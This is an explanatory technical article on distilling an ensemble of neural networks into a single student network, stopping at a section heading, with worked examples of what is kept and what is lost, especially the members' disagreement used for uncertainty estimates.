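# Distilling an Ensemble into a Single Network and What Is Lost

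## What an ensemble provides and how distillation copies it

An ensemble is a set of models whose outputs on the same input are combined into one prediction. An ensemble of neural networks usually makes fewer errors than a single network of the same design, and its predicted probabilities tend to be more reliable. It also takes more computation, because every member has to run on every input. The usual way to avoid this is knowledge distillation, which trains a single network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of the ensemble, its teacher. After training, the student runs without the ensemble.

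Whether the student can replace the ensemble depends on what the ensemble is used for. A user who needs only the most likely label may lose very little, but one who relied on the members' disagreement as a warning may lose that warning altogether. Better training would not bring it back, because averaging the members' predictions discards some of the information about how they disagreed.

### Why averaging helps and what it costs

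Most of these models are classifiers, which compute one raw score, or logit, for each possible label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

A deep ensemble consists of M networks with the same architecture and the same training data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, gave the usual recipe. Each network starts from different random weights and goes through the data in a different random order, which turned out to be enough to make the members differ. Giving each member its own resampled dataset, an older technique for ensembles of decision trees, made the results worse; such a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the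 members' probabilities:

$$\bar p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y\mid x)$$

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Multi-Teacher Ensemble Distillation*, give two standard reasons why an ensemble's average should beat its individual members. One is that independent errors partly cancel. If each member's error has variance σ² and the errors are uncorrelated, the average of M members has an error variance of σ²/M. Real members share their data and architecture, so their errors correlate, which limits the benefit. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two members, averaging ten of them reduces the variance only to 0.55σ², and adding more cannot reduce it below 0.5σ².

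The other reason concerns negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct answer. Because this function is convex, the NLL of the averaged prediction is never higher than the average of the members' NLLs. Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to the correct label. Their NLLs are 0.105 and 2.303, which average 1.204, while the ensemble's average probability of 0.5 has an NLL of 0.693. Averaging therefore protects against picking a bad member, but a good member can still do better than the ensemble on a given input, as the first member does here.

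In practice, an ensemble improves substantially on a single network, but the gain levels off early. On ImageNet, a large benchmark of labeled photographs, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured an error of 22.17% for one network, 20.46% for two, 19.10% for five and 18.68% for ten. NLL fell from 0.959 with one network to 0.809 with five and 0.789 with ten. On both measures, five networks gave almost nine tenths of the improvement that ten gave.

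*Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2022) notes that the computation and memory an ensemble needs grow linearly with its number of members, in both training and use. An ensemble of M networks therefore needs about M times as much of each as a single network. Training happens only once, and the members can train in parallel, but the extra computation and memory for use are needed with every query. Distillation removes this recurring demand by replacing the ensemble with a single network.

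### The distillation loss

A student network can copy an ensemble by training on the full list of probabilities the ensemble assigns to each input. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) calls these probabilities soft targets and uses them to distill a speech recognizer from ten networks. Training only on the ensemble's top answers would discard most of what it computed. In the paper's example, a good classifier shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than the probability of "carrot". Such ratios carry information about how the ensemble generalizes.

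The trouble is that tiny probabilities hardly affect the training loss. The remedy is a temperature T, a number that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_T(k)=\frac{\exp(v_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j/T)}$$

If the logits for car, garbage truck and carrot are 5, 2 and −1, the probabilities at T = 1 are about 0.950, 0.047 and 0.002. At T = 4 they are about 0.590, 0.279 and 0.132. The order is the same, but the student also gets a strong signal about the second and third classes at the higher temperature.

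The full loss for one input, in the form that Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, write down, is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\bigl[-\log q_1(y^*)\bigr]+(1-\alpha)\,T^2\Bigl[-\sum_k \bar p_T(k)\log q_T(k)\Bigr]$$

Here $q_T$ is the student's output at temperature T, $\bar p_T$ is the ensemble's softened output, and $y^*$ is the correct label. The first bracket is the ordinary supervised loss, always computed at temperature 1. The second is the cross-entropy between teacher and student, which is smallest when the two softened distributions are equal. The weight α sets the balance between the two. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the soft targets. Stanton and colleagues set α to zero in their main experiments so that the student would learn only from the teacher.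 After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

The factor T² looks arbitrary until one takes the derivative. The gradient of the second bracket with respect to the student's logit $z_k$ is

$$\frac{1}{T}\bigl(q_T(k)-\bar p_T(k)\bigr)\;\approx\;\frac{z_k-v_k}{N\,T^2}$$

where $v_k$ is the teacher's logit, N is the number of classes, and the approximation holds when T is large and both sets of logits average zero. One factor of 1/T comes from dividing the logits. The other appears because high temperatures push both distributions toward uniform, so the difference between them shrinks too. Without a correction, doubling the temperature would cut the influence of the soft targets to about a quarter while the label term stayed as it was. Multiplying by T² cancels this, and an experimenter can then try different temperatures without changing the balance between the terms. The approximation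 also shows what a very hot softmax does: the student ends up matching the teacher's logits themselves, including the very negative ones, which may be mostly noise.

The transfer set is the set of inputs on which the student is trained to match the teacher. It can be the original training data or new inputs, and the soft-target term needs no labels. The choice of transfer set matters more for ensembles than for single teachers. Nam and colleagues point out that members which have fitted their training data almost perfectly give nearly identical outputs on it, so training a student only on that data exposes it to hardly any disagreement among them.

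Nam and colleagues soften each member's output and then average the results, whereas Stanton and colleagues average first and then soften. The two methods give the same target at temperature T = 1, but generally give somewhat different targets at other temperatures. Either way, the student trains toward a single average, which is called mean distillation.

### Total, data and knowledge uncertainty

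An ensemble provides more information than its average prediction. Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, distinguish two reasons why a prediction can be uncertain. Data uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a smudged digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Knowledge uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge about kinds of input that were rare or absent in its training data. More training examples of the right kind reduce knowledge uncertainty but not data uncertainty, so the distinction is useful to anyone deciding which examples to pay annotators to label.

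The measure behind both is entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$. It is zero when one label has all the probability and largest when the labels are equally likely. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For an ensemble,

$$\underbrace{I}_{\text{knowledge}}=\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}-\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m}H(p_m)}_{\text{data}}$$

Total uncertainty is the entropy of the averaged prediction, and data uncertainty is the average entropy of the members' predictions. Total uncertainty minus data uncertainty is I, the mutual information between the label and the choice of member, which is zero exactly when all the members give the same distribution.

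Two small ensembles with two members each show why the average alone is not enough.

| | Ensemble A | Ensemble B |
|---|---|---|
| First member | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.1) |
| Second member | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.9) |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Total uncertainty | 0.693 nats | 0.693 nats |
| Data uncertainty | 0.693 nats | 0.325 nats |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.368 nats |

In ensemble A, both members assign each of the two classes a probability of 0.5. In ensemble B, each member assigns a fairly high probability to a different class. The average prediction is the same for both ensembles, and so is any quantity computed from it.

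*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) reviews objections to the decomposition. One is that the average entropy of the members is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the real noise in the data, since it depends heavily on which models are in the ensemble. Mutual information is therefore best read as measuring how much these particular members disagree, and how well it tracks ignorance has to be tested empirically.

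### Why one probability vector cannot hold the disagreement

A student cannot learn the members' disagreement even if it trains on them one at a time instead of on their average. A short calculation shows this using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$, which measures how far a distribution q is from p and is zero only when they are equal.

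Let q be the student's output on some input, and average its divergence from the members. Writing out the logarithm of the ratio gives

$$\frac1M\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m\|q)=-\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)-\frac1M\sum_m\sum_y p_m(y)\log q(y)$$

In the last term log q(y) does not depend on m, so the average over members passes through to the probabilities and turns them into $\bar p(y)$:

$$=-\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)-\sum_y \bar p(y)\log q(y)$$

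Now add and subtract $H(\bar p)$ and group the terms:

$$=\Bigl[H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)\Bigr]+\Bigl[-H(\bar p)-\sum_y\bar p(y)\log q(y)\Bigr]=I+\mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,q)$$

The average divergence from the members to the student equals the mutual information plus the divergence from the members' mean to the student. This result is well known in information theory. *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) states it as the compensation identity, which also covers unequal weights, and *Position* (2026) derives it by the same steps as here. Setting q equal to the mean shows that the mutual information I is the average divergence of the members from their mean. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used a disagreement score to find contentious images. Their score sums these divergences over the M members, so it equals M times I.

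As a numerical example of the identity, suppose the student outputs (0.6, 0.4). Its divergence from the mean (0.5, 0.5) is 0.020 nats. For ensemble A, the average divergence over members is also 0.020. For ensemble B, the two members' divergences are 0.226 and 0.551. Their average is 0.388, which equals 0.020 plus the mutual information of 0.368.

The term I does not contain q, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. Training on the members separately therefore gives the same gradient as training on their mean, and the student moves toward (0.5, 0.5) for both ensembles. A student with a single probability output cannot encode whether it copied A or B, however large it is or however long it trains. Whoever runs the training can see the 0.368 nats as a lower bound on the loss, but the finished student keeps no record of them.

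For a plain average with fixed weights, the loss against the teachers' mean and the average of the losses against each teacher differ by a constant, so they have the same gradient. Flouro and Chadwick recommend training on the mean because it converges faster and avoids conflicting pressures from disagreeing teachers, but that cannot be right as stated in this case. A difference could arise only if each training step used one randomly chosen teacher, which would add noise to the gradient.

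Ensembles A and B still give the student the same target if the direction of the divergence is reversed. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) uses the divergence from student to teachers and shows that several teachers then reduce to a single target, the normalized geometric mean of their probabilities. The rest of the loss is again a constant that the student cannot affect. For both A and B, the geometric mean is also (0.5, 0.5).

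The student's output sets an upper limit on how much the ensemble's members disagree, because mutual information can never exceed total uncertainty. If a faithful student puts 99% on one label, the members cannot have disagreed much at that input. When the student is uncertain, which is when it would be useful to know whether the members disagreed, its output is consistent with anything from full agreement to complete contradiction. To keep more of this information, the student needs a richer output. Malinin and colleagues had theirs predict the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors. Such methods are called distribution distillation.

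### Scoring the student

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the top label is correct. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy. In the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.8 gets 80 of them right. The standard summary is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin b, and weights the gaps by the number of predictions $n_b$:

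$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

If 60 of 100 predictions have an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.80, and the other 40 have an average confidence of 0.60 and an accuracy of 0.55, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

A useless model can have a perfect ECE. For example, a model that always outputs (0.5, 0.5) is perfectly calibrated on data with two equally common classes. NLL does not have this weakness, because its expected value is lowest only when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. But NLL can get worse while accuracy improves, as it did in a deep image classifier that Guo and colleagues trained. The network's test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, while it became overconfident and its NLL rose. Accuracy, ECE and NLL do not depend on how the members disagreed, so a student can match the ensemble on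 all three and still give the same output for A and B.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs come from a different source than the training data, and the literature uses the term for two separate tests. Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020), in *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, applied 16 kinds of corruption, among them noise and changed contrast, to small photographs at five levels of severity and measured accuracy and ECE. A corrupted photograph still has a correct label, so this tests whether the model predicts that label and lowers its confidence by an appropriate amount. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters. No digit is a correct label for a letter, so this tests only whether the model flags the input as unfamiliar. The entropy of the ensemble's prediction on letters rose as they added members. The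 members disagreed least on the letter I, which looks like a 1.

The usual metric for flagging unfamiliar inputs is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The uncertainty score can be mutual information or total uncertainty, and a mean-distilled student still provides the latter. Mutual information is not clearly the better detector. Schweighofer and colleagues compared many measures and found that, contrary to the common assumption, data uncertainty often accounted for most of the performance in OOD detection. A student that has lost the decomposition may therefore still be able to flag unfamiliar inputs. A separate risk is that the student may not match its teacher on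 these inputs, because the distillation loss ties the two together only on the transfer set, which unfamiliar inputs by definition do not resemble.

Fidelity is how closely the student's predictions match the teacher's, right or wrong. Stanton and colleagues measure it as the share of test inputs on which both pick the same top label, and as the average KL divergence from teacher to student. Agreement has to be compared with a baseline, because two accurate models agree on many inputs even if neither was trained on the other's outputs. A model with 75% accuracy, for example, must agree with a 95% accurate one on at least 70% of inputs. As a control, Stanton and colleagues train a second student on an independent teacher and check whether the first student agrees with its own teacher more than the second student does with that teacher.

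How much fidelity matters for accuracy seems to depend on the setting. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which looks at networks distilled into copies of themselves, found that student and teacher never agreed 100% of the time, but that agreement tended to be higher when distillation helped more. For language models on reasoning tasks, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak correlation between agreement and performance. Fidelity matters more clearly for uncertainty, because a student that does not track the ensemble's probabilities does not reproduce its uncertainty estimates.

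The last measure puts different experiments on one scale. The retained share is the part of the ensemble's gain over a single network that the student keeps:

$$\text{retained share}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{single model}}{\text{ensemble}-\text{single model}}$$

The retained share works for scores where lower is better, because the signs cancel. With the ImageNet figures for one and ten networks, a student with an error of 20.0% would have a retained share of about 62%. The share can exceed 100% or be negative. It is also unstable when the ensemble's gain is small. If the gain is half a percentage point, a random variation of 0.2 points in the student's score changes the share by 40 points. For a fair comparison, the baseline should be a network of the student's own size trained in the ordinary way.

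### Majority votes over sampled answers

Large language models are so costly to train that few people build deep ensembles of them. A common substitute runs one model many times. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, have the model write out its reasoning before answering, with some randomness in the choice of words, so that each run produces a different reasoning trace r and possibly a different final answer a. The method, self-consistency, returns the most frequent answer:

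$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf 1(a_i=a)$$

Voting over sampled reasoning traces is a form of averaging. If each trace is treated as a member that puts all its probability on one answer, the average over traces is the list of vote shares. As the number of samples grows, these shares approach the model's overall probability of each answer, $P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$, where the sum runs over traces $r$. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, voting over 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the length-normalized probability of its trace made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model assigned its traces similar normalized probabilities. Compute again grows linearly, so 40 samples take about 40 times as much as one, although Wang and colleagues note that 5 or 10 samples bring most of the gain.

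The members of this "self-ensemble" all share one set of weights, unlike those of a deep ensemble. Separately trained networks can correct each other's systematic errors, but voting over samples from one model reduces only the random errors of individual runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting can succeed even if a single run is right only 30% of the time, provided that the wrong answers are scattered. More samples make the vote more likely to select the model's most probable answer. If the correct answer has probability 0.3, more samples therefore help when no wrong answer has more than 0.2, but hurt when one wrong answer has 0.4.

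The votes also indicate uncertainty. Wang and colleagues found that the share of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy. This share reflects the spread of one model's runs, so it cannot show what a differently trained model would have concluded. But it is easier to distill than the disagreement in a deep ensemble. Each trace ends in a single answer, so each member's own entropy is zero, and the mutual information equals the total uncertainty of the vote shares. An even split can only mean that half of the traces ended in each answer, so the ambiguity between ensembles A and B cannot arise. A student that learned to output the vote shares would therefore keep all of the disagreement over answers, but one trained only on the winning answers would get no information about how close the votes were.

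## A speech recognizer distilled from ten networks

Buciluă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil introduced ensemble distillation in *Model Compression* (2006), before the technique had that name. In 2015, Hinton and colleagues applied a version of it to a commercial speech recognizer.

### Model compression with synthetic data

In 2006, Buciluă and colleagues used a large ensemble of many kinds of model as the teacher and one small neural network as the student. They tested the method on eight problems, each with two classes. A network trained on a small labeled dataset tends to overfit, but an ensemble can label any number of new inputs. The researchers therefore generated many synthetic inputs, labeled them with the ensemble, and trained the student on the labeled data.

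The synthetic inputs have to resemble real ones. *Knowledge distillation* (Bodensteiner, 2020) describes the MUNGE method. For each example, the algorithm finds the most similar other example in the dataset. It then swaps each feature's value between the two with a fixed probability, adding random noise if the feature is numerical. Each pass over the data produces one altered copy of the whole dataset, and the next pass starts again from the originals so that the copies don't drift away from them. Simpler methods did worse. For example, drawing each feature at random from its range produces many combinations that never occur in reality.

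The student performed about as well as the ensemble while being "1000 times smaller and 1000 times faster", according to Cerqueira, Torgo and colleagues (2021) in *Model Compression for Dynamic Forecast Combination*. It also did considerably better than the best single model in the ensemble. Ba and Caruana, in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, write a little more cautiously that the small networks were "often" as accurate as their teachers. Accounts differ on what the student copied. Bodensteiner writes that the ensemble supplied hard class labels, Hinton and colleagues write that it supplied logits, and Ba and Caruana (Caruana co-wrote the 2006 paper) refer to scores. If Bodensteiner is right, plentiful inputs were enough without soft targets.

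Papamakarios (2015), in *Distilling Model Knowledge*, measured how the choice of inputs affects the student's accuracy. He distilled an ensemble of networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset into a network with a tenth as many hidden units as one member of the ensemble. The ensemble's accuracy was 98.67%, and a small network trained on the true labels reached 97.14%. The student reached 97.46% with the original images as its transfer set, 97.60% with synthetic digits from a generative model, and 91.98% with random noise.

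Even the best of these students had a retained share of just 30% in accuracy, but it kept much more of the ensemble's advantage in its probabilities. Its NLL was 0.083, against 0.182 for the ordinary small network and 0.053 for the ensemble, a retained share of 77%.

Ba and Caruana distilled a speech ensemble of nine convolutional networks into a very wide network with a single hidden layer. The student misidentified 20.0% of speech sounds, compared with 23.6% for the same design trained on labels and 18.5% for the ensemble, so it kept 71% of the ensemble's improvement over the label-trained network. Ba and Caruana attributed the remaining gap to a shortage of unlabeled audio, which forced them to reuse the training recordings that the ensemble had probably overfitted.

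### Ten acoustic models and one student

Hinton and colleagues worked with a slightly outdated version of the acoustic model in Android voice search. The model took 26 frames of audio, spaced 10 milliseconds apart, and assigned a probability to each of 14,000 labels. Each label stood for part of a speech sound in a particular context. A decoder then searched for the words that best fit both these probabilities and a language model. The acoustic model was a neural network with eight hidden layers and about 85 million parameters, trained on about 2,000 hours of spoken English, or 700 million examples.

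The ensemble consisted of ten such networks that differed only in their random starting weights. The student had the same architecture as each member, so the saving came entirely from running one network instead of ten. It trained on both the soft targets and the true labels, with a relative weight of 0.5 on the labels. Hinton and colleagues tried temperatures of 1, 2, 5 and 10.

| | Frame accuracy | Word error rate |
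|---|---|---|
| Single network | 58.9% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble of ten | 61.1% | 10.7% |
| Distilled network | 60.8% | 10.7% |

For frame accuracy, the retained share is (60.8 − 58.9) ÷ (61.1 − 58.9) = 1.9 ÷ 2.2, or 86%. The published figures are rounded, so the true value could be between 82% and 91%.

The student kept the ensemble's whole improvement in word error rate, but that improvement was only 0.2 percentage points, or about 46 words on a test set of 23,000. Hinton and colleagues attribute the small gain to a mismatch in objectives, since the networks were trained to label frames rather than to get words right.

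They contrast their result with an earlier distilled acoustic model, which closed only 28% of the gap between a small network and a large one. That experiment used a temperature of 1, but its student was also smaller than its teacher, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of temperature.

A more useful comparison, which is missing, would be with a student distilled from one 58.9% network on the full data. It would show how much of the 1.9-point gain came from the ensemble and how much from training on soft targets of any kind. Ba and Caruana ran this control on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. Their shallow network had an error of 21.8% when it trained on labels, 15.1% when it copied one convolutional network, and 14.2% when it copied four, so most of the gain did not need an ensemble. The case is not quite parallel, because the single teacher, with an error of 12.0%,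 was already far better than the shallow network, and the students had a million extra unlabeled images.

### What soft targets teach

The label for an audio frame is one of 14,000 possibilities, so it can convey at most log₂ 14,000 ≈ 13.8 bits. Soft targets can also differ between inputs that share a label. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, one handwritten 2 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, and another 2 has the reverse.

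To test how much a student can learn from soft targets, Hinton and colleagues trained a large network on MNIST with strong regularization and randomly shifted images. It made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network trained without either made 146 errors, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at a temperature of 20. The smaller network's transfer set contained no shifted images, so it must have gained the benefit of shifting through the soft targets.

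They then removed every 3 from the transfer set. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 test 3s correctly, or 87%, though it had never trained on one. It learned about 3s only from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher assigned to other digits. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the student's bias for 3, a constant that it adds to that logit for every image, was much too low, since 3 was never the right answer during training. Raising the bias by 3.5 multiplies the odds of a 3 against any other digit by about 33. With this correction the student got 98.6% of the 3s right but made 22 more errors on the other digits. The 98.6% is somewhat inflated, because Hinton and colleagues chose the correction that worked best on the test set.

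A transfer set of only 7s and 8s gave an error of 47.3% over all ten digits, and a similar correction reduced it to 13.2%.

The 3s were unfamiliar only to the student. The teacher had trained on thousands of them and could pass on what it had learned, so these results don't show that a distilled network copes well with inputs that are new to both networks. The teacher has no knowledge of those inputs to pass on, and the useful response to them is a warning. The experiment also shows that a network can produce good rankings but bad probabilities, since the student systematically underestimated the chance of a 3 before the correction.

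In its other test, the same team trained the acoustic model on 3% of the speech data, about 20 million examples. With ordinary labels, the model's frame accuracy peaked at 44.5% and then fell rapidly as it overfitted. With soft targets, it settled at 57.0% without early stopping, which closed 87% of the gap to the 58.9% that the model reached on all the data. The teacher had trained on all the data, so its soft targets carried information about the other 97%. According to *Dark knowledge*, the team's slides (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean), these targets came from a single network with 58.9% accuracy, so this test did not distill an ensemble.

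Part of the benefit may come from discouraging overconfidence, which any target below 100% does, whether or not it shows which classes resemble each other. Label smoothing gets this effect without a teacher by moving a little probability from the correct label to all the others. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation via Label Smoothing Regularization* (2019) argues that this regularization is at least as important as the information about similar classes, and reports that a method with no teacher performed comparably to normal distillation.

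However, *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) found that teachers trained with label smoothing produced worse students, even when the smoothing had made the teachers more accurate. The paper's explanation is that smoothing erases the differences in how much an example resembles each wrong class. The result with the missing 3 supports the same conclusion, because uniform smoothing would give "3" the same small probability on every image, and no student could learn from that what a 3 looks like. Regularization may well account for much of the gain on an ordinary dataset, but it cannot explain how the student learned to recognize the missing 3.

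Soft targets can even convey facts that follow no pattern. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) randomly assigned one of three labels to each point in a set of points in a plane and trained a teacher to memorize them all. They then trained a student on 60% of the points. The student got about 30% of the other points right when trained on the labels alone, roughly the same as guessing, but about 50% when trained on the soft targets. The soft targets had revealed some of the shape of the teacher's function, including the parts that encoded the held-out points.

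The student can inherit its teacher's failures in the same way. In another experiment by Behrens and Zdeborová, teachers had memorized sums in modular arithmetic without learning the general rule. Students that copied them at a temperature of 10 did not learn the rule either, even after training five times as long. At low temperatures, where soft targets are almost the same as labels, a student with enough data could learn the rule and outperform its teacher.

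### Six translation models and one student

Freitag, Al-Onaizan and Sankaran (2017), in *Ensemble Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, trained six German-to-English networks from different random starts on the same 3.9 million sentence pairs, and averaged their probabilities for each successive word. This ensemble translated all the German training sentences, and the student trained on these translations as if a person had written them, without using the ensemble's probabilities as targets.

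BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its word sequences overlap with those of a human translation. On the 2015 test set, a single network scored 27.4 and the ensemble 29.8. The student scored up to 28.8 when trained only on the ensemble's translations, and up to 29.4 when trained on the human translations too, without the sentences where the two differed too much. That best student kept 2.0 points of the ensemble's 2.4-point gain over the single network, or 83%. A much smaller student, with 300 hidden units per layer instead of 1,000, scored 27.8, slightly above the full-size single network.

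Freitag and colleagues also ran the control that is missing from the speech experiment. When a single network of the student's own size served as the teacher, the best student scored 28.8. That is 58% of the ensemble's gain with no ensemble involved. The ensemble did add something. In each of six training setups that the paper reports for both teachers, the ensemble's student scored higher, by between 0.2 and 1.3 points. But a high retained share clearly does not mean that the student acquired that share of what the six networks knew jointly. Some of it comes from the second round of training, with targets that are more consistent than human translations. (Later studies of translation ensembles transferred more than the finished text.)

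A higher-scoring teacher did not produce a better student. Freitag and colleagues had the ensemble choose whichever of its candidate translations was closest to the human reference. This raised the teacher's BLEU score to 33.7, but its best student scored only 28.9.

Neither the speech study nor the translation study measured how much the ensemble members disagreed, or whether the student could flag the inputs on which they did. Neither tested inputs from an unfamiliar source, such as a language the recognizer had never trained on, or reported calibration or fidelity. The student's frame accuracy of 60.8% and the ensemble's 61.1% imply only that the two agreed on at least 22% of frames. The real figure was surely much higher, but later experiments found that even accurate students can differ considerably from their teachers.

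### Retinal blood vessels

In medical imaging, uncertainty estimates matter as much as labels. In *Uncertainty-Aware Retinal Vessel Segmentation via Ensemble Distillation*, Fadugba, Manescu and colleagues (2025) trained networks to classify each pixel in a photograph of the retina as blood vessel or not. Their ensemble had five networks, all with an architecture designed for this task. They trained the main student by mean distillation. They used the public datasets FIVES, which has 800 images (200 for testing), and DRIVE, which has 40 (20 for testing).

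The Dice score is twice the overlap between the predicted and true vessel areas, divided by the sum of the two areas, so 1 is perfect. Lower is better for ECE and NLL.

| | Dice | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIVES: single network | 0.8857 | 0.0063 | 0.0324 |
| FIVES: ensemble of five | 0.8905 | 0.0068 | 0.0273 |
| FIVES: student | 0.8817 | 0.0065 | 0.0298 |
| DRIVE: single network | 0.8052 | 0.0201 | 0.0772 |
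| DRIVE: ensemble of five | 0.7895 | 0.0259 | 0.0744 |
| DRIVE: student | 0.8141 | 0.0178 | 0.0653 |

Fadugba and colleagues conclude that the student is a viable alternative to the ensemble, with comparable segmentation and calibration. On FIVES, though, the student's Dice score is lower than the ordinary single network's, so its retained share of the ensemble's gain is negative (−83%). The student kept about half of the gain in NLL. There was no gain in ECE to keep, because the single network was slightly better calibrated than the ensemble.

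On DRIVE the student beat its teacher on all three measures, but the teacher had worse Dice and ECE than a single network, so the retained share is meaningless here. With 20 test images and no error bars, it is also hard to tell how much of the student's lead is luck. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network ten times with random units switched off and averages the results, did slightly better than the student on all three measures on DRIVE, but it requires the extra runs.

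A second student matched the members' internal representations instead of their average prediction. It had about the same Dice score as the first on FIVES, but its ECE was nearly twice as high (0.0124), and its NLL was worse than the single network's on both datasets.

Fadugba and colleagues do not report mutual information or any test on images from a different source. A clinic with a different camera would still not know whether the student can flag photographs on which the five networks would have disagreed.

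## The multi-view account of why an ensemble can be distilled

The student in the speech experiment had the same architecture as each of its ten teachers, yet it classified audio frames better than a network of that design trained in the ordinary way. A single network can therefore hold most of the ensemble's gain, but ordinary training does not find the weights that do so. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*, studied this puzzle in image classifiers, where it is harder to explain. Their networks label about 100% of the training images correctly, so distillation cannot be repairing a failure to fit the data. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, the test accuracy of networks with different random starts has a standard deviation of only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, yet averaging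 the outputs of ten networks adds 3 to 5 points, so the ensemble is not just making up for a few unlucky members.

Averaging cancels random errors, which lowers NLL but need not change which label scores highest. If every member guesses at random, their average has a lower NLL than a typical member, but its accuracy is still at chance. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained networks on artificial data with Gaussian inputs, whose labels came from a linear function or another network. Accuracy varied more between random starts on this data than on photographs, so an ensemble had more random variation to remove. Yet the ensemble did not gain a full point of accuracy over a single network in any of 112 setups, and in most it did slightly worse. The accuracy gain from ensembling therefore seems to depend on something about photographs.

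### Learning one view and memorizing the rest

The proposed answer is that a photograph usually contains several separate clues to its label, called views. For example, the wheels, windows or headlights alone are enough to recognize a car. Most photographs of cars show all three, but one taken from the front may show no wheels.

Suppose, for example, that there are only two classes, cars and cats. The views of a car are wheels and headlights, and those of a cat are eyes and ears. In 80% of the images, both views of the correct class appear at full strength (multi-view data). In the other 20%, only one does, each equally likely (single-view data). Every image also contains one view of the wrong class at a tenth of full strength, since a headlight, for instance, may look a little like a cat's eye.

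A network that trains on the labels quickly learns one view of each class, and its random starting weights determine which. Suppose it learns wheels and ears. It can now classify all the multi-view images and half of the single-view ones, which together make up 90% of the training set. These images then almost stop affecting the weights, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct logit has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Once the correct logit leads by 10, the gradient's size is about 0.00005. A photograph that shows both wheels and headlights therefore adds almost nothing to what the network learns about headlights.

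The other 10% of the training images still have a large loss, but there are too few of them for the network to learn the missing views. Instead, it memorizes these images using the noise in each one. It ends with 100% accuracy on the training set and 90% on new images.

A second network with a different random start has an even chance of learning headlights instead of wheels. The chance that all M members learn the same view of a car is 2^(1−M), which is about 6% for five members and 0.2% for ten. A modest ensemble therefore almost certainly covers both views of both classes.

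Suppose a photograph of a car shows both car views and a faint trace of a cat's eye. The ensemble's outputs for car and cat are in the ratio 2 to 0.1, while a single network that recognizes cats only by their ears outputs 2 to 0. Both classify the photograph correctly, so training on the label favors neither. Training on the soft targets favors the ensemble's output, and the student cannot reproduce the 0.1 until it responds to cats' eyes. It therefore learns a view from pictures of cars that it will need for cats whose ears are hidden. Hinton and colleagues' student network, which recognized 3s without training on any, probably learned in a similar way.

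### What the theorems state

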